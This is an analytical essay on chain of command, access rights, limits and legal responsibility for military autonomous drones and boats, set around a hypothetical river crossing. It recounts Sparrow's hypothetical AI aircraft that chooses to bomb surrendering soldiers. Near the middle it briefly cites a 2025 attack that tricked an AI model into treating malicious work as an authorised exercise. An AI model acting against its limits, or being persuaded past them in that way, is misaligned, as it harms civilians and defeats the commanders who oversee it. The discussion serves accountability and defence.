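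The United States says that its AI doesn't select targets autonomously. Tan reads the directive as showing that the military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for attack, and he knows of no report that it does. He adds that the Pentagon hasn't directly said it isn't deploying them. The directive is weak evidence for his reading, because it sets out how officials can approve such weapons but doesn't list what they have approved. Tan also says that Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. That will depend more on whether a person still chooses the targets than on how the jet skis steer.

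## Responsibility and authority in the chain of command

The captain commands the river crossing, but she may have borrowed some of the vehicles from another unit, and she didn't write their software. If a vehicle kills a villager, at least five people or groups will have contributed to the death.

The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making. Authority lets a commander decide what happens and use the troops and equipment she has been given. Responsibility means she must answer, legally and morally, for what her unit does and fails to do. Decision-making turns a general aim into specific orders. At the river, the sergeant makes most of the decisions using authority delegated by the captain, who remains responsible for the whole crossing.

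| | Decides | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Commander (the captain) | The mission, its limits and whether to use the vehicles at all | Her orders, and what she failed to prevent |
| Operator (the sergeant) | Tasks and approvals within those limits | Her own orders and approvals |
| Unit that owns the vehicles | Which vehicles it lends and for how long | Their condition, and passing on known faults |
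| Staff | The limits they draft in a commander's name | Whether the limits are accurate and clear |
| Developer | Default settings and updates | Whether the software works as described |

The captain can't give orders to the developer, which is a company, but the developer's updates can change how her vehicles behave as much as an order can. The US Army set up an office for "mission autonomy" in February 2026, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* reports that it plans to send software updates to units that may already be fighting. If an update arrives during a mission and changes how the boats choose a landing, the sergeant's training no longer matches how her boats behave. A sensible rule would let the captain postpone any update until the mission ends.

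An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, proposes that Australia decide when an update to AI targeting software requires a new legal review, because existing policy commits the military to a review only when it acquires the software.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

NATO defines mission command as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that even Russia's rigid style of command leaves execution to subordinates, so the idea means little unless subordinates also decide as much as possible for themselves. It quotes John Boyd, an American air force colonel and theorist, who described the original German version as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to allow wide freedom in how to do so.

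This contract requires a commander who states an intent and a subordinate who understands it, can refuse or report back, and is answerable for the result.

The first premise holds, but the captain has to tell a machine much more than she would tell a human subordinate. Boyd thought the German system was strong because its officers could leave so much unsaid. With a machine, anything she leaves unsaid is either set by a default or missing from its instructions, as the village was.

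Autonomous vehicles can act on a commander's intent only in part. Suppose a boat is sent to deliver ammunition to a company at a river landing, but the company moves two kilometres downstream during the night. A human crew that found the landing empty would realise that the ammunition was meant for the company, and would call or go looking for it. An autonomous boat programmed to reach the landing would unload there and report success. Software built on a language model might infer that the boat should find the company if it had been given the captain's briefing, but an army would have to test how often it did.

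Present systems can report back, and they can reject orders that are impossible or exceed a stored limit. This ability is much narrower than a soldier's, because a rules program can block an order only in situations that somebody listed in advance and that its sensors can detect. A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as one to shoot people who are surrendering, even if nobody listed that situation beforehand.

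Mission command in the full sense requires a subordinate who can be held responsible. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot. Mission command in this sense can therefore extend from a captain to a sergeant, but not from the sergeant to a robot.

A commander who delegates a task to an autonomous vehicle remains responsible for it, as The Cipher Brief and others argue, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that understand nothing. But soldiers also take more care when they know they will have to explain their actions. An autonomous boat has no such restraint, so testing and enforced limits have to provide it.

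Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, objects in an essay for the Modern War Institute that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". It is therefore fair to hold the commander responsible for delegated actions only if she knew roughly how the system would behave and could set binding limits on it.

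Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who runs the Army's mission autonomy office, wants units to task a formation of robots "much like they do a manned formation", according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Giving an order to either formation may well be similar, but the two differ most when the order turns out to be wrong.

### Two units claim the same drones

Two of the sergeant's six aircraft belong to the battalion's reconnaissance platoon, which has lent them to the captain until four o'clock. At half past three, a neighbouring company comes under fire and sends both aircraft a task. If the software always follows the latest order, the two companies' operators can keep overriding each other, and the aircraft may fly back and forth until their batteries run down.

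Access rights can prevent this by setting out what each person may do with each vehicle, such as see its position, watch its camera, give it tasks, change its limits or lend it to someone else. The neighbouring company might be allowed to watch the camera but not to move the aircraft, and the picture may be all it needs. If it needs more, the software should send the request to the battalion commander, who has authority over both companies, and leave the recorded loan in place until he answers.

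Both companies also have to see the same record. Ukraine, which fields about 400 types of drone, shares this information through Delta, its battlefield management software. According to CSIS, volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it gained functions as the war required them, including preventing drones from interfering with one another, distinguishing friendly drones from hostile ones, streaming live video and sending secure messages. CSIS describes software of this kind as tracking "whose drone is where", which lets a unit check whether an unfamiliar drone is friendly before jamming it.

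Ukraine's Delta system grew from the needs of frontline units, and CSIS contrasts it with systems meant to let a commander micromanage the whole force. But a shared picture of who has each drone doesn't establish who should have it. CSIS doesn't describe how two Ukrainian units settle a dispute over a drone that both can see.

American units may not even see a dispute. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta connects every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, unlike the fragmented US systems. CSIS adds that each US service is building its own software on top of or beside the Pentagon's Maven system, and that every drone maker supplies a control program for its drones. In May 2026, the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson to make their systems exchange data, which CSIS calls a step in the right direction but only a patch.

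### A higher headquarters takes a boat

The battalion wants one of the captain's two boats to fetch wounded soldiers while that boat is in midstream carrying a loaded ground vehicle. The battalion commander can take the boat because he is the captain's superior, but how he does so matters.

If a senior commander's staff send an order straight to an autonomous boat that a sergeant is controlling, she sees it turn round for no apparent reason. She may take this for a fault and order it back. The staff's order should normally go through her captain, or at least appear on her screen with the name of whoever gave it.

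The battalion may also not know how much the captain needs the boat. Suppose each boat delivers one load every half hour, starting at a quarter past four. Two boats deliver all four loads by a quarter to five. If the battalion takes one boat after its first delivery, the other has to bring the last two loads, and the fourth arrives at a quarter past five, after the deadline. Software can calculate this delay instantly and show it to the battalion before the order takes effect. The battalion commander may still decide that the wounded matter more, but he will know that the captain's last load will be late.

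Priority rules determine which of two valid orders the software carries out first when nobody has time to discuss them. It is reasonable to put the wounded before supplies, but ranking orders by the sender's seniority is a poor rule because a general's routine request would override a captain's emergency. Whatever the rule, a boat that is ordered to collect wounded while carrying a ground vehicle for an ammunition delivery should finish its crossing and unload first. Turning round would delay the ammunition, and the vehicle would leave no room for the wounded.

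### Control passes to another operator

When a sergeant hands control of the vehicles to a corporal, there is a risk that for a while both of them control a vehicle, or neither does. In a safe procedure, the corporal reviews each vehicle's task, limits, battery level and what it will do if it loses its link, and then accepts control. The software transfers the vehicle at a single moment, and the vehicle confirms its new operator. The sergeant can then still see the vehicle on screen but can no longer command it.

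Handing over twelve vehicles at 20 seconds each takes four minutes. If the team needs help every 50 seconds on average, about five requests will arrive during the handover. It is better to hand over the team in groups, such as the boats and then the aircraft, and to avoid starting while a boat is crossing.

When a sergeant hands control to a corporal, the approvals she has already given are easy to overlook. If she approved a boat launch for five past three, the boat will leave under the corporal's supervision based on a judgment he didn't make. The software should list such approvals and have him renew or cancel each one. If the sergeant is too badly wounded to hand over control, the captain needs the right to transfer it without her.

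### An order breaks an earlier limit

Shortly before five, the landing comes under fire, and the captain wants the last boat to use the village slipway, inside the 300-metre limit. Whether she may order this depends on who set the limit and why. If she set it to avoid waking the village, she can lift it. If the brigade set it to protect civilians, she has to ask the brigade. Nobody can lift a limit the law imposes, such as the ban on attacking people who surrender.

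Each limit needs an owner and a stated reason. When the software rejects an order, it can then display "The brigade set this limit to protect civilians, and only the brigade can lift it", which is more useful than "Order rejected". Letting the newest order win is reasonable when both orders come from the same person, but it would also let a captain accidentally cancel a limit set by her superior.

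Oktenli wants the program that enforces such permissions to run outside the AI system, where an enemy can't use persuasion to override it. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers misled an AI model into treating its task as part of an authorised defensive exercise. He would also make the system pause before any high-stakes action and abort if permission doesn't arrive in time. Pausing and aborting makes sense for a gun, or for a boat that hasn't yet left its mooring. The essay describes what such a mechanism should do but reports no tests of one.

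He also warns that checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from their sequence. In the river crossing, for example, the brigade agrees to lift the limit for the last boat, whose next load happens to be the ground vehicle with the machine gun. Together, the brigade's approval of the landing and the captain's approval of the load would put a machine gun in the village, which nobody approved.

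An ally's limits can conflict with a commander's own. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's software and must ask over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" It suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model version and the data source, and that the commander acknowledge each one. This would use some of the 90 seconds but make clear what the commander knew.

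### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes the best-known argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken the facts and acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried in this case.

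He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that fighting without such responsibility treats the enemy like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who decided to kill their relatives and why. He then considers each candidate for responsibility and rules them all out.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict or control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

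If a commanding officer sends a machine into battle and it really chooses its own targets, her orders influence what it does but don't determine it, so it would be unfair to punish her for its choices.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment requires someone who can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse if the punishment proved undeserved. No existing machine comes close to suffering in this way. If one ever could, sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, and an army would lose its main reason for building it.

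Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders don't fully control them, but not enough to be fully responsible for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument depends on what "autonomy" means. He concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His argument applies only to a machine that acts on goals of its own. He thought the weapons of 2007 fell well short of that, and so does a drone that recognises trucks and waits for a good moment. Software that works out its own plan from a general goal is harder to classify.

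In Sparrow's view, requiring human approval doesn't entirely remove the problem. A pilot may approve each shot but rely on a computer that has already labelled every aircraft on the display as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame. The sergeant is in the same position whenever she approves a plan based on labels from her aircraft.

### What the law asks of a commander

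Under the principle of command responsibility, a commander is accountable for war crimes by subordinates if she failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them, as Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contain a version of this principle. Under Article 86, she is accountable only if she knew about the crime or had information that should have led her to expect it.

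This principle fits machines badly because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime. A drone can't, so the captain can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. She can still be guilty of failing to prevent a crime by the sergeant, and she answers directly for her own orders. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), also by Oktenli, notes that the duties to spare civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions bind a commander who sends a swarm just as they bind one who orders an artillery strike.

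Criminal law usually requires intent or something close to it, so a careful commander who makes an honest mistake has generally committed no crime. This means that no individual is guilty for some deaths caused by autonomous vehicles, as is also true of artillery. The state remains responsible for its unlawful acts even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

Oxford Political Review argues that autonomous weapons obscure responsibility because they divide a decision among the machine, its developers and its operators. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, adds that programmers can't predict how learning software will develop in use, and that commanders don't understand how it reaches its decisions. These problems make an investigation harder, but armies have always divided decisions among many people, and a court can find several of them responsible for different parts of the same event.

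### Replies to Sparrow

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility, so the makers of a weapon and the civilian and military superiors who control its use can each bear a share. This weakens Sparrow's argument by elimination, which looks for one person to carry all the blame, but it also risks making each share too small to matter.

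The official US position resembles Schulzke's. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a system. Such a list is useful only if each person on it knows beforehand what they will be accountable for.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". It answers part of Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the officer has agreed to the risk. It would also give a general a strong reason to ask difficult questions before signing. But signing doesn't give her control over the machines, and an army could use a willing general to shield everyone else from responsibility.

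Wood (2024) thinks the problem is mostly exaggerated, because in almost every case some human clearly decided to deploy the weapon and is responsible for what follows. A related reply is that a commander who can choose whether to send a weapon controls whether it causes harm, even if she can't control the details. Both replies are convincing when she knew the risk, but much weaker if someone misled her about it.

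Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, agrees that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide on force, but points out that there is also a moral objection to refusing to use AI that could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians. This objection counts against Sparrow's conclusion that armies should never use such a machine, but it doesn't identify who should answer for one.

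### When software chooses the moment

Suppose the battalion lends the captain four attack drones. Scouts have found three enemy launcher trucks driving along a road across the river. The captain authorises an attack on those three trucks, and the sergeant approves it as a group task to be completed before five o'clock. The software chooses when to strike before that deadline. At 4.22 the drones destroy the trucks and also kill the driver of a civilian van beside them.

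The captain had considered this danger and judged it acceptable. About three civilian vehicles pass the trucks each hour, and each is close enough to be hit for about 20 seconds. That adds up to one minute in every sixty, so she put the risk at less than 2 percent.

But the software waits until all three trucks are close together, when the drones are most likely to hit them, rather than striking at a random moment. The trucks are close together when they stop at a crossroads to let other traffic pass. If a civilian vehicle is beside them at half of those stops, the real risk was 50 percent, about thirty times her estimate.

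Who should answer for the driver's death depends largely on who knew about the waiting rule.

| What investigators find | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The captain's training covered the rule | The captain |
| An update added the rule and nobody told the unit | The developer, and whoever released the update |
| The owning unit had seen this happen in an exercise and kept quiet | The owning unit |
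| The sergeant saw the van in time to cancel and did nothing | The sergeant |
| The van came out of a hidden lane and everyone had taken care | Probably no individual, though the state may owe compensation |

If the sergeant habitually approved strikes without looking, the captain knew it, and the sergeant's conduct amounted to a crime, the captain would also answer, under command responsibility, for letting it continue. "Should answer" in the other rows is mostly a moral judgment, and the legal consequence might be a reprimand or a claim for damages instead of a trial.

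Sparrow's main argument doesn't apply here, because the software had no ends of its own, and he concedes that a strike like this is closer to artillery. But he also says that, although an occasional death for which nobody is responsible is a regrettable accident, it is unethical to use a weapon that *typically* makes it impossible to identify the responsible person. An army that usually can't find out who knew what could fail that test even with quite simple software.

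Responsibility for an attack depends partly on how the drones make decisions as a group, which engineers fix long before the mission. In *Whose Decision Was It?*, Oktenli distinguishes three arrangements. If each drone attacks only when its own conditions are met and people confirm each step, the confirmations are easy to trace. If the operation succeeds when enough drones get through, no single drone's conduct shows whether the attack was lawful. If one drone leads and the rest follow, the decision is easy to locate, but every follower inherits the leader's errors. Oktenli wants legal reviewers to establish, before a swarm flies, at what point a person makes a judgment in each of its modes.

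He also asks for logs that nobody can alter. A good log would show whether the drones' sensor readings matched, the software's confidence level, and which factor settled the decision and when. Here it would show that the waiting rule was satisfied at 4.22. But a log records what the sensors reported, which may differ from what was there. If the software had labelled the van as a fourth truck, the log would show no sign of the error. An enemy can deliberately cause the same kind of hidden error by feeding a swarm false information for weeks. The log also can't show whether the captain knew about the rule, so investigators need her training record and the notes that came with each update.

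The responsibility gap would be wider if the software had chosen the targets as well. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that a test in Ukraine left the final decision to attack to the machine. The last human decision would then be the launch. Under Wood's reply, a person would still be responsible, but how much that person decided would depend on how tightly they had limited the area, the time and the kind of target.

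### New commands, careers and controllers

The Pentagon is reorganising the people who buy and use autonomous vehicles. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the defense secretary announced a plan on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a service such as the Army or Navy. A memo the same day created Project Agincourt to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project.

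The Pentagon set up an office for unmanned systems in July 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it took over the buying and development of all autonomous ground vehicles, nearly all uncrewed surface vessels and the department's swarming software, and that it shares this responsibility for underwater vehicles with the admiral in charge of submarines. According to the National Law Review, the office will probably stay small, with the services keeping most of the money and making most of the purchases.

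Vincent reports that a later project memo, dated 30 November, gave the project until 4 December to direct the services on robotics careers, until 31 December to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress, and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander.

Accounts differ on what the plan requires from Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires legislation. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, as he did with Space Command in 2019. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The National Law Review's account is more convincing because it cites the statute and a precedent. A Senate committee has proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with narrower buying powers. The November memo says that if Congress doesn't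 act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

On 1 October, the Army's acting secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to the National Law Review. He also ordered autonomous units in branches from armour to engineering, a single executive in charge of buying autonomous systems, and more careers in robotics.

Those careers might reduce the problem of the waiting rule. Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* reported that, in 2024, Army special operations officials were developing a warrant officer post called robotics technician. These specialists would plan robot operations, fit them into larger operations and manage the expendable vehicles, and the more senior specialists would advise commanders. Someone in that job could have told the captain what the software was waiting for.

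According to Ryan, the Autonomous Warfare Command will support the existing regional commands, such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East, so commanders in each region should keep control of operations. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which West and Strasiser promise to let each region choose its own mix of systems. The new command is therefore meant to help supply and prepare the vehicles, which others will usually order into action.

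The announced plans don't settle the disputes at the river: whether a battalion may take a boat in midstream, who may lift a limit that the brigade set, and whether a captain can postpone an update. If the new command supplies a team with its own specialists, it could add another claimant to the vehicles.

Common controllers will make these questions more pressing. Shephard Media's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* reports that the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command all looked for controllers in 2026 that could handle several kinds of vehicle at once. Such controllers should simplify training and handovers. But incompatible equipment prevents some disputes, because a neighbouring company can't take over the captain's aircraft if its controller can't communicate with them. Once every company carries the same controller, only access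 rights will prevent such a takeover, and somebody with authority over both companies will have to set those rights before the mission.
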